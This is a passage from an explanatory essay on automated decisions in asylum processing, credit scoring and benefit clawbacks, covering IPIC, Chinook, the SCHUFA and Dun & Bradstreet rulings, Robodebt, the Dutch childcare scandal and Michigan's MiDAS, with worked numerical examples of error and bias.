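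In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and officers ought to refuse 100 from each. Officers skim the files from the country rated green and catch 40 of the 100, but they examine the files from the country rated red closely and catch 90. In the records, people from the red country then appear more than twice as likely to deserve refusal. If the Home Office uses those records to update the ratings, the red country will keep its rating.

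The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, so no court ruled on whether it discriminated. The department promised to redesign the tool but did not accept that it was unlawful, and people it had rated red received no general review of their refusals. The department now publishes a record of a later tool, which the Open Rights Group opinion describes as routing visitor visa applications by their likely complexity. Asylum claimants have no such record of the software used in their cases.

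The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool suggests which people enforcement teams should deal with next and what action the teams should take. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it in 2024 after a long freedom of information dispute. The documents reportedly show that officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office has described IPIC as a rules-based tool and said that officials review every recommendation.

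Requiring officials to explain only the recommendations they reject could matter more than how sophisticated the software is. Say an official gets 40 recommendations a day and doubts ten of them. If each explanation takes five minutes, rejecting those ten takes 50 minutes that she could save by accepting them. There is a good reason to require explanations, since they expose officials who depart from the rules out of prejudice. But officials can also accept a recommendation out of prejudice, and then they leave no explanation for anyone to check. The Home Office has published no error rate for IPIC, and it is hard to define one, because a person wrongly moved up the list may just receive a visit sooner.

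Open Rights Group's *New report*, from 27 October, lists IPIC alongside software that estimates the ages of people seeking asylum. A program that is usually right to within two years can tell a boy of 14 from a man of 30, but people can do that without software. Disputes tend to be about whether someone is 17 or 19, and the program would be close to useless for settling them. A mistake could put a child in accommodation with adults.

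### Germany's dialect reports

The German software is unusual because its developers can measure its mistakes by testing it on recordings of people whose origins they know. The immigration authority has put its accuracy for the main Arabic dialects at around 85%. Whether that is good enough to catch people who lie about where they come from depends on how many applicants lie.

Suppose 2,000 people say they are Syrian and 1,900 of them are telling the truth. If the dialect software is right 85% of the time for both groups, it will correctly flag 85 of the 100 who are lying and wrongly flag 285 of the 1,900 who aren't. More than three-quarters of the people it flags are therefore honest. A caseworker who hears that the software is "85% accurate" could easily assume that most of them are lying.

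The report can't be the sole ground for refusal, which is sensible given this arithmetic. The claimant is also better placed than a claimant in Britain with an ACS summary, because the dialect result is in her file, where her lawyer can see it. She knows what she has to answer and can explain, for example, that her mother came from Iraq or that she grew up near the border, though the caseworker may not believe her.

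### Canada's triage and its spreadsheet

Canada's immigration department began using machine learning in 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from China and India, and later extended it to other countries. The system identifies routine applications and can automatically mark them as eligible, though an officer still checks for things such as a criminal record. Officers review all other applications, and the system does not refuse applications or recommend refusal.

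Under this arrangement, the software cannot make the worst individual mistakes, but it can still treat groups unequally. If it learned from past approvals that applicants from one city are rarely routine, honest people from that city will wait longer and face more scrutiny. The department has published an assessment of the system's risks, so outsiders can at least challenge its reasoning. The British legal opinion cites Canada as an example of how the Home Office might use AI for clear cases instead of using it to summarise every applicant's case.

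Chinook is much simpler and has caused more anger. The department built it on Microsoft Excel to show officers many applications as rows in a spreadsheet and help them write up decisions. The department says it contains no AI. Immigration lawyers blamed it for bulk refusals with near-identical wording that hardly mentioned the applicant. They also objected that officers' working notes in the spreadsheet were not kept, so a court could see only what the officer had copied into the official record.

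Canadian judges have been unwilling to overturn a refusal just because an officer used software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant argued that Chinook had tainted the decision on his work permit. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and considered whether it was reasonable and the procedure fair. Under this approach, a court can still reject a template refusal that ignores the applicant's evidence, whether a person or software wrote it. But the approach doesn't protect an applicant whose refusal seems well reasoned but relies on a document the officer never opened.

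### When the judge has a summary too

An appeal is meant to protect claimants in Britain from a faulty summary, because a judge hears the case afresh. But judges have long files too, and official guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, accepts that AI can help summarise large amounts of text if the judge checks the result. It advises against using AI for legal analysis. Judges don't generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so a party may never learn that the judge used an AI summary.

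A judge's AI summary differs from a caseworker's because lawyers for both sides can point out at the hearing anything the judge has missed. The Open Rights Group opinion acknowledges this when it discusses how judges might use AI to prepare. The hearing largely protects a claimant who has a good barrister, but one without a lawyer may not realise that the judge has missed anything.

If the caseworker and the judge use summary tools built on similar models, both summaries may omit the same hesitant sentence from the middle of the transcript. The appeal would then be less independent of the original decision than it appears. I know of no study that has tested this on asylum files, but researchers could do so cheaply by running old transcripts through several models and checking whether they omit the same facts.

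## What automated credit decisions have done to fairness and recourse

Researchers can test credit decisions in ways they can't test asylum decisions, because a lender usually finds out whether a borrower repaid. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race. It covers who gets a loan, what they pay and whether they default. These outcomes don't always improve together, since a program can reject fewer applicants and still charge some borrowers more.

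### From a score to a refusal or a price

A cut-off turns a credit score into a yes or a no, but many lenders also turn it into an interest rate. Suppose a lender raises money at 5%, lends it for a year, and recovers 40% of the sum from borrowers who default. If p is the chance of repayment, the lender breaks even at the rate r for which

p(1 + r) + 0.4(1 − p) = 1.05

A borrower with an estimated 98% chance of repaying would pay 6.3% interest, and one with a 90% chance would pay 12.2%, so an eight-point drop in the estimate nearly doubles the rate. If the drop comes from a mistake in a borrower's credit file, one bank will refuse her a loan and another will overcharge her.

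Loan officers used to consider what economists call soft information, which is hard to record on a form. An officer might know that a shop is always busy, or that the factory where the applicant works is about to close. There is decent evidence that people can pick up something a score misses. In *Screening Peers Softly* (2016), Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues studied Prosper, an American website where individuals lent money to strangers. The lenders saw a broad credit category instead of the borrower's exact credit score, yet they predicted default 45% more accurately than the exact score did. They also saw ordinary financial facts, so soft information explains only part of their accuracy, but they relied on it more when judging people with poor credit.

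Loan officers also respond to their own incentives. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues examined a British high-cost lender that assigned applications to its staff more or less at random. Among borderline applicants, immigrants and older people were more profitable in the long run than others, which means staff had been too reluctant to lend to them. The firm judged its staff on short-run results, and by that measure there was no bias. A machine-learning rule aimed at long-run profit would have removed the bias and made the firm more money.

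Discretion over price has a worse record. The American mortgage lender Countrywide let its loan officers and outside brokers charge more than a borrower's risk justified. In 2011 it agreed to pay $335 million to settle the Justice Department's claims that it had charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more than white borrowers with similar credit.

### The same risk at a different price

It is hard to tell whether a lender charges someone more because of her race or her credit risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) separates the two by using the pricing rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages. These companies charge lenders for credit risk according to a published grid, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, and they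 bear the loss if the borrower defaults. The lender therefore has no credit-risk reason to charge one borrower more than another in the same cell of the grid.

Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid significantly higher rates than others of equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues put the cost at over $450 million a year, counting both these mortgages and those the government insures through the Federal Housing Administration. On mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the rate gaps at fintech lenders, which process applications online, were similar to those at other lenders. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps on government-insured loans issued between 2009 and 2015, and on refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

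The earlier working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) was more favourable to algorithms. It found that minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more to buy a home and 3.6 more to refinance, and that the gap was 40% smaller at fintech lenders. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points cost about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan.) The published results are much more mixed, so the 40% figure needs that caveat.

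An algorithm could produce this gap without any information about race. The working paper suggests that lenders may charge more where they face little competition, or to people who seem unlikely to shop around. Software could learn to set prices this way as well as a salesman can. AI agents that compare credit offers for borrowers might make the practice less profitable, and PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that 63% of American adults would let one do so for them.

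### Automating the paperwork

The best evidence that automation can reduce discrimination in approvals comes from a programme in which lenders didn't have to judge risk. During the pandemic, the US government guaranteed more than $800 billion in small-business loans through the Paycheck Protection Program. It set the terms, paid private lenders a fee and let them decide whom to serve first. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated business owners' race from their names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans.

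Fintech lenders made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of fintech loans, 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% of loans from small banks. That comparison alone doesn't show prejudice, because software also makes small loans cheaper to process and lets a lender reach places where it has no branches. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to get their loan from a fintech lender, but only 12.1 points more likely once Howell and colleagues accounted for the size, location and type of business. Those differences therefore explained about 70% of the gap.

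Two further comparisons are more convincing. Partway through the programme, some small banks started using outside software to process applications. The share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points more than at similar banks that didn't use it. The difference was still 4.3 points after adjusting for the kinds of firms the banks served. The second comparison used about 280,000 applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each one to a lender almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get the loan at conventional lenders, but there was no gap at fintech lenders.

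Where an application was sent also affected whether the firm got a loan from the programme at all. Black-owned firms sent to a conventional lender were 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up without one. Automation also helped more in areas with more racial hostility, which Howell and colleagues measured partly by racist Google searches. Since the government bore all the losses, a banker couldn't easily defend the difference as caution about repayment.

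A sceptic can point out that lenders who approve loans quickly may approve bad ones. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023), found that loans from fintech lenders were much more likely to show signs of fraud. Howell and colleagues say that differences in fraud can't fully explain their results, and it's hard to see how fraud would explain why approvals of similar applications differed by race only at conventional lenders. Their paper discloses that one of the five researchers worked for Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents for lenders.

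The larger limitation is that these programs checked payrolls and forwarded files but didn't predict who would repay. The study is good evidence for taking prejudiced people out of clerical work, but it can't show that a scoring model is fair.

### A better model can widen the gap

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used data on American mortgages to predict default with both traditional statistical methods and machine learning, then modelled how lenders would set prices if they switched to machine learning. Machine learning predicted default better, but in the model Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch.

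A simplified example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. An old model estimates that every applicant in two groups of 100 has a 94% chance of repaying. A new model detects a difference the old one missed, and estimates 97% for some applicants and 87% for others. The higher estimate goes to 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second.

Under the old model, a lender that prices loans with the earlier formula charged everyone 9.1%. Under the new model, it charges 7.0% to people with the higher estimate and 14.7% to people with the lower one. The average rate falls to 8.6% in the first group and rises to 10.1% in the second. If the lender instead used a cut-off of 95%, the old model would have refused everyone, while the new one would approve 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second, giving more people in both groups loans but creating a gap between the groups.

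Fuster and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which approvals would probably rise for every group but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Little of the difference came from the new model using other data as proxies for race. Most came from its ability to find more complicated patterns, so removing every proxy for race would not have closed the gap.

Whether this is unfair depends on what happens to the people whose estimates fell. If they really are more likely to default, a cheap loan could have harmed some of them, because a borrower who can't repay ends up with a debt and a damaged credit file. But higher interest payments also make default more likely, so a lender can partly cause the outcome it predicted.

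### People with thin files

A score can also be inaccurate for one group because the lender has less information about its members. Someone with a thin file has had few loans or cards, so lenders have little evidence of how she handles debt. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used American credit scores are noisier predictors of default for historically underserved groups, and that thin files were the main cause.

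Noise hurts people even if the score is right on average. Say 60 of 100 applicants have a 96% chance of repaying and 40 have an 80% chance. A lender that requires at least a 91% chance would like to approve the 60. If their files are too thin to tell them apart, all 100 look like average applicants with a chance of just under 90%, and the lender refuses everyone. The score is perfectly calibrated, but 60 good borrowers go without a loan. (Noise can also help people. With 80 good borrowers and 20 bad ones, the average would be above the cut-off and all 100 would get a loan.)

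Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the gap in mortgage approval rates between disadvantaged groups and others. A more sophisticated model wouldn't achieve this, because the credit files lack the necessary information. A lender could add records of rent payments, which would help people who have always paid their rent but never had a credit card. However, PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A lender therefore has to check whether a new record helps it identify good borrowers or mostly reflects the kind of neighbourhood applicants live in.

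### Language models as underwriters

A language model can read an applicant's explanation of her circumstances, which may help if she has little credit history, but it can also bring in associations that aren't in the application. Bowen, Price and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked leading models of the time to recommend a decision and an interest rate. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the models to use no bias almost eliminated this gap.

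The experiment doesn't show what a bank's system would do, because a lender shouldn't tell a model an applicant's race and newer models may behave differently. But names, addresses and schools can suggest race, and it's worrying that one sentence in the instructions made such a difference. An applicant couldn't know whether her lender had included that sentence.

### When a score is itself a decision

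Approval rates don't explain why a bank turned down a particular applicant. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to remove entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad description of its methods, but said the inputs and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

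EU data protection law gives people additional rights over solely automated decisions, including a right to information about the logic involved. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman who had been refused a loan sought this information from SCHUFA, the company that produced her credit score. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, she couldn't have used this right against SCHUFA. She could have asked the bank, but banks generally don't know how the score works. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

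Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it falls under one of the law's exceptions and has the required safeguards. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on the German court's description of how banks use scores. Another bank could say that it considers a score alongside everything else. An applicant can't test that claim, because she knows only her own result and would need to see the bank's records. If the bank approves two in every hundred applicants with low scores, the score practically determines the outcome, but if it approves forty, the score probably doesn't.

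### What explanation a company owes

In an Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

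An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that a credit agency owed a woman a proper explanation of its automated assessment of her, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already told her enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to enable her to understand which of her data the agency had used and to challenge the result, even if the model was complex.

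The CJEU suggested that a company could meet this duty by telling a person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Sending a mathematical formula isn't enough, because few customers could understand it, and describing every step in the calculation isn't enough either.

The judges also limited the use of trade secrets. A company that wants to keep something confidential must show it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't settle the matter in the company's favour in advance. This is a considerable improvement on the 2014 German ruling that let SCHUFA keep its formula from a customer. Recourse is still slow, though. CK's case concerned a contract that would have cost €120 a year, and she was still in court more than five years after an Austrian court first agreed with her.

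### American refusal notices

Americans who are refused credit can find out why without winning a lawsuit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must state the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons have to be specific, so a lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, so she knows where to dispute a mistake. PYMNTS notes that an applicant's rights over a rent record therefore depend on how the lender obtained it.

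These duties were still in force in 2026, but the government had withdrawn its advice on how they apply to algorithms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, had stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex models must still give specific reasons. A circular the next year warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on the government's sample form if it didn't describe the real one. The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the withdrawals. A lender that can't explain its model is still breaking the law, but it may now worry less about action by the CFPB.

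The Bureau then stopped recognising disparate impact as discrimination under Regulation B in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. The Bureau argued that the Act's wording covers only discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race or sex. Lenders still may not use a neutral-looking factor as a deliberate proxy for race. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law group NCLC, lists the three major changes that took effect on 21 July, none of them to the notice duties.

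The CFPB's new rule weakens one of the main arguments for algorithms, that an investigator can test a model for bias. If she found that a scoring model refused far more Black applicants than white ones because of a factor that barely helps predict repayment, she would also have to show that the lender meant to disadvantage them, and rerunning the model can't show that. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, which welcomes the change, stresses that disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act and that state laws are unaffected. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

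Some states are going the other way. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. A bank that uses AI to refuse a loan will also have to show the customer all the data it used and give her a way to correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, which matters to borrowers who have fallen behind and need more time to pay.

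### One refusal, explained three ways

A hypothetical woman in Ohio applies for a personal loan from a lender that uses logistic regression. The model starts at 2.6 and adds or subtracts an amount for each fact about her. The total is the logarithm of her odds of repaying, and the lender requires at least 2.3, or about a 91% chance of repayment.

| | Her figure | Effect on her total | Typical approved applicant | How far she falls short |
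|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 4 years | +0.4 | 14 years | 1.0 |
| Card balance as a share of her limit | 70% | −1.4 | 30% | 0.8 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Annual income | $40,000 | +0.8 | $55,000 | 0.3 |

Her total of 1.8 corresponds to a chance of about 86%, so the lender refuses her. The missed payment is an error by her phone company, which recorded a bill as unpaid although she had paid it on time.

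The lender could send the applicant a notice with a generic reason from the sample form, such as "limited credit experience". The reason is true, since her short credit history is where she falls furthest behind the typical approved applicant. But she can do little about it except wait or try another lender. She could order her credit report and look for errors, although nothing in the notice suggests that an error affected the decision.

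A ranked list of all four factors would be more useful. She would see the missed payment in third place, know that it was wrong and dispute it. Correcting it would raise her total to 2.4, and the lender would approve the loan. But the list wouldn't show that this correction was enough, so she might assume that the third reason hardly mattered and give up. The order also depends on which applicant the lender compares her with. If the lender compared her with an approved applicant who had the same income, no missed payments, a six-year history and a card balance at 35% of the limit, her card balance would come first and her short history third.

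The lender could instead tell her the smallest change that would have led to approval, as *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) proposes. This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested. If her card balance had been 45% of her limit instead of 70%, she would have reached 2.3. With a limit of $8,000, she needs to pay off $2,000. This is the only one of the three explanations that gives her a definite target, but someone applying for a loan may not have $2,000 to spare, and the lender could raise its cut-off before she returns.

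Telling a rejected applicant only the smallest change that would have won approval also hides any mistake in her file. She could spend months finding $2,000 when a letter to the phone company would have solved the problem. The explanation is useful if her file is accurate, but she needs to see the data to find an error. A lender could easily provide both. A customer in Colorado should be able to find a false entry because the bank will have to show her the data it used.

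All of this is harder with a more complicated model. The effect of paying off $2,000 may depend on her income and the age of her accounts, so there may be no single correct ranking of the factors. A lender can still rerun her application with a lower balance and see how the result changes. With a language model, the lender would need to do this many times, because the model's answers can vary from run to run.

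She could not tell from any of the three explanations whether the lender treats women or Black applicants worse than others, because each concerns only her own file. They would help even less if the lender had approved her loan but charged her more than a white borrower with the same risk. Because she had accepted the loan, she would receive no notice of refusal and would probably never know she was paying more.

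## Who answered when automated benefits systems went wrong

Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used software to look for benefit claimants who had been overpaid. They then demanded repayment from many who owed little or nothing, and took money from people the software had wrongly flagged. Courts, auditors and inquiries have since established who made the decisions, so it's possible to check whether anyone was held accountable for these mistakes.

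### A year's income divided by 26

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. Its software compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the department's benefits office, with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often the whole year.

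Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A casual worker packs fruit in 13 fortnights of the year. She earns A$2,000 in each, reports it and receives no benefit. In each of the other 13, she earns nothing and receives the A$500 she is entitled to. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

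| | Fortnights she worked | Fortnights she didn't | Any fortnight, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$0 | A$500 | A$50 |

The averaged figures imply she was entitled to only A$50 in each fortnight when she received A$500. The software therefore produces a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. A woman who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed for half the year and hid her wages would owe the same amount, and the annual total can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

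Averaging would have done less harm if most claimants had earned steady wages. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed government data for the royal commission into the scheme and found, according to ANU Reporter, that almost nobody who earned money while on benefits had stable earnings. He had warned about averaging in 2017, but thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

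### The check that the department removed

LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but relatively seldom and usually with the claimant's agreement. When the figures didn't match, an official investigated and could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, claimants had to do that work themselves and might need payslips from more than five years earlier. The department had been pursuing about 20,000 mismatches a year, but by late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

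Reaching a person didn't necessarily help. A youth worker with unpredictable shifts told a Senate committee that Centrelink had advised them to guess each fortnight's earnings. The worker did so and later received a huge debt, and sending in payslips "didn't change a thing", according to evidence reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022). Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Centrelink took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, without warning her. Mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices also gave evidence to the royal commission.

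Robodebt raised a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Albanese's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably using a broader definition.

The department had many chances to stop. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the scheme might need new legislation. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal these rulings, so no higher court considered the question. The claimants who won got recourse, but the department kept averaging the income of people who hadn't appealed. The government abandoned the practice only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court test case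 brought by Deanna Amato, a claimant represented by Victoria Legal Aid.

### Who answered in Australia

The government refunded the money it had collected through averaging, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Scott Morrison apologised in parliament in June 2020. He had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister in 2015 and was prime minister by the time the scheme collapsed.

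The royal commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It referred parts of its report to four bodies, including the federal police, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that two former heads of the Department of Human Services had broken the code of conduct, Kathryn Campbell 12 times and Renée Leon 13 times. Both had left the public service, so it couldn't discipline them.

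The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first refused to investigate the six people referred to it, arguing that the royal commission had already examined the matter, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It later investigated them, and in March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) describes what they did. Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, led colleagues at Social Services to believe that the scheme would not involve averaging, though he knew averaging would be central to it. In 2017 Serena Wilson, at Social Services, misled the ombudsman, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of her department's reply.

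Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted over these findings. The commission could make witnesses answer its questions, but the law bars prosecutors from using those answers against them. The commission judged that, without the pair's admissions, the remaining evidence would leave reasonable doubt. In Bovens's terms, compelling answers gave the commission an explanation but made one possible consequence, prosecution, much harder to impose.

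The commission also cleared Morrison of corruption. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that this rejects key findings of the royal commission. The decision vindicates him on corruption, but a minister who is not corrupt can still fail to ask an obvious question, and the royal commission had also criticised him for not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared from the proposal.

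### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Dutch state pays parents an advance towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to choose applications for officials to review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that having a non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that officials reviewing a high-scoring application had no information about why the score was high.

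This machine-learning model was opaque even to the people using it, but it only selected files, and officials decided whether to reclaim the money. An anti-fraud team found many of the families without the model, sometimes by treating every customer of a suspect childcare agency as a suspect.

The tax authority's interpretation of the law caused much of the harm. Say a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €11,000 and the mother must pay €1,000. If she could prove only €900 of her payments, the authority could reclaim the entire €11,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so a parent could get a hearing before a human judge and still lose the whole benefit over €100. The authority also refused payment plans to many parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, and some parents who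 asked for their files received pages officials had blacked out.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the agency had treated one group of families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on it. The families' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing until the government had to respond. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed ministers, civil servants, judges and parliament itself.

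The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another, for its use of nationality data.

### Compensation gets stuck

Palmen is now the minister in charge of redress, which has proved very difficult. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a government update, says that 69,000 people applied and that the state recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each victim received at least €30,000, and the average was over €40,000.

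Even the number of victims is disputed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say at least 20,000 parents were wrongly recognised as victims. If that's right, they make up nearly half of the total. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for people the state had wronged.

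One family received about €690,000 because officials believed the tax authority had stopped the mother's allowance without warning. A court has since found that the authority had repeatedly asked her in writing for evidence, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*. The family's lawyer says an appeal is likely.

Other families lost far more than €30,000. One mother faced demands, deductions and withheld payments of more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, though some of the demands were justified. The state seized part of her wages, and she says she lost her home twice. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state was also liable to her three children, as De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports. The judges treated the family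 as exceptional, so other children can't simply rely on the ruling.

A flat payment of €30,000 is quick, but it ignores how much each family lost. Compensation based on actual losses accounts for those differences, but in June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on actual losses were completely stuck. Clearing the backlog would take about 18 years at the current pace, according to Joop's opinion piece *De Raad van State beschermde de overheid. De rechtbank trekt een grens*.

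The Council stopped fining the agency for lateness after concluding that fines no longer sped anything up. A lower court refused to follow and kept imposing penalties of €50 a day, up to €15,000, because parents would otherwise have no way to enforce a judgment (Blik op nieuws, *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*). The human attention that critics of automation want is expensive, and the Dutch state has struggled to provide it even to people it admits it harmed.

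### Michigan's accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia's Robodebt scheme by automating accusations of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013 and compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. It could spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks, repeating Robodebt's averaging mistake on a smaller scale.

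After finding a mismatch, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information, and gave her ten days to reply. The questionnaire often went to an online account that she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she didn't answer, the system could find her guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case. She then had to repay the disputed sum plus a penalty of four times that amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a bill for $5,000 before interest. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds. State auditors found that most calls to the agency's helpline went unanswered.

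The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to September 2015. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement, 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false, nearly a quarter of them with a person involved. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors staff prevented. But a 44% error rate is terrible, and it's hard to believe that staff were examining these cases properly.

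Lawyers at a University of Michigan clinic noticed that many of their clients had the same problem. A group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in 2015, local journalists covered the story, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. It later refunded about $21 million. Steve Gray, who ran the clinic, went on to lead the agency.

People waited much longer for damages. The agency had demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and taken his tax refunds before admitting its mistake. He sued for himself and others in 2015, and the state argued that it couldn't owe them damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages when the state took their property without due process. The state settled for $20 million that October. The agency's director moved to another post in 2017, and no court appears to have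 held an official or a software contractor personally liable.

### Simple programs and deliberate choices

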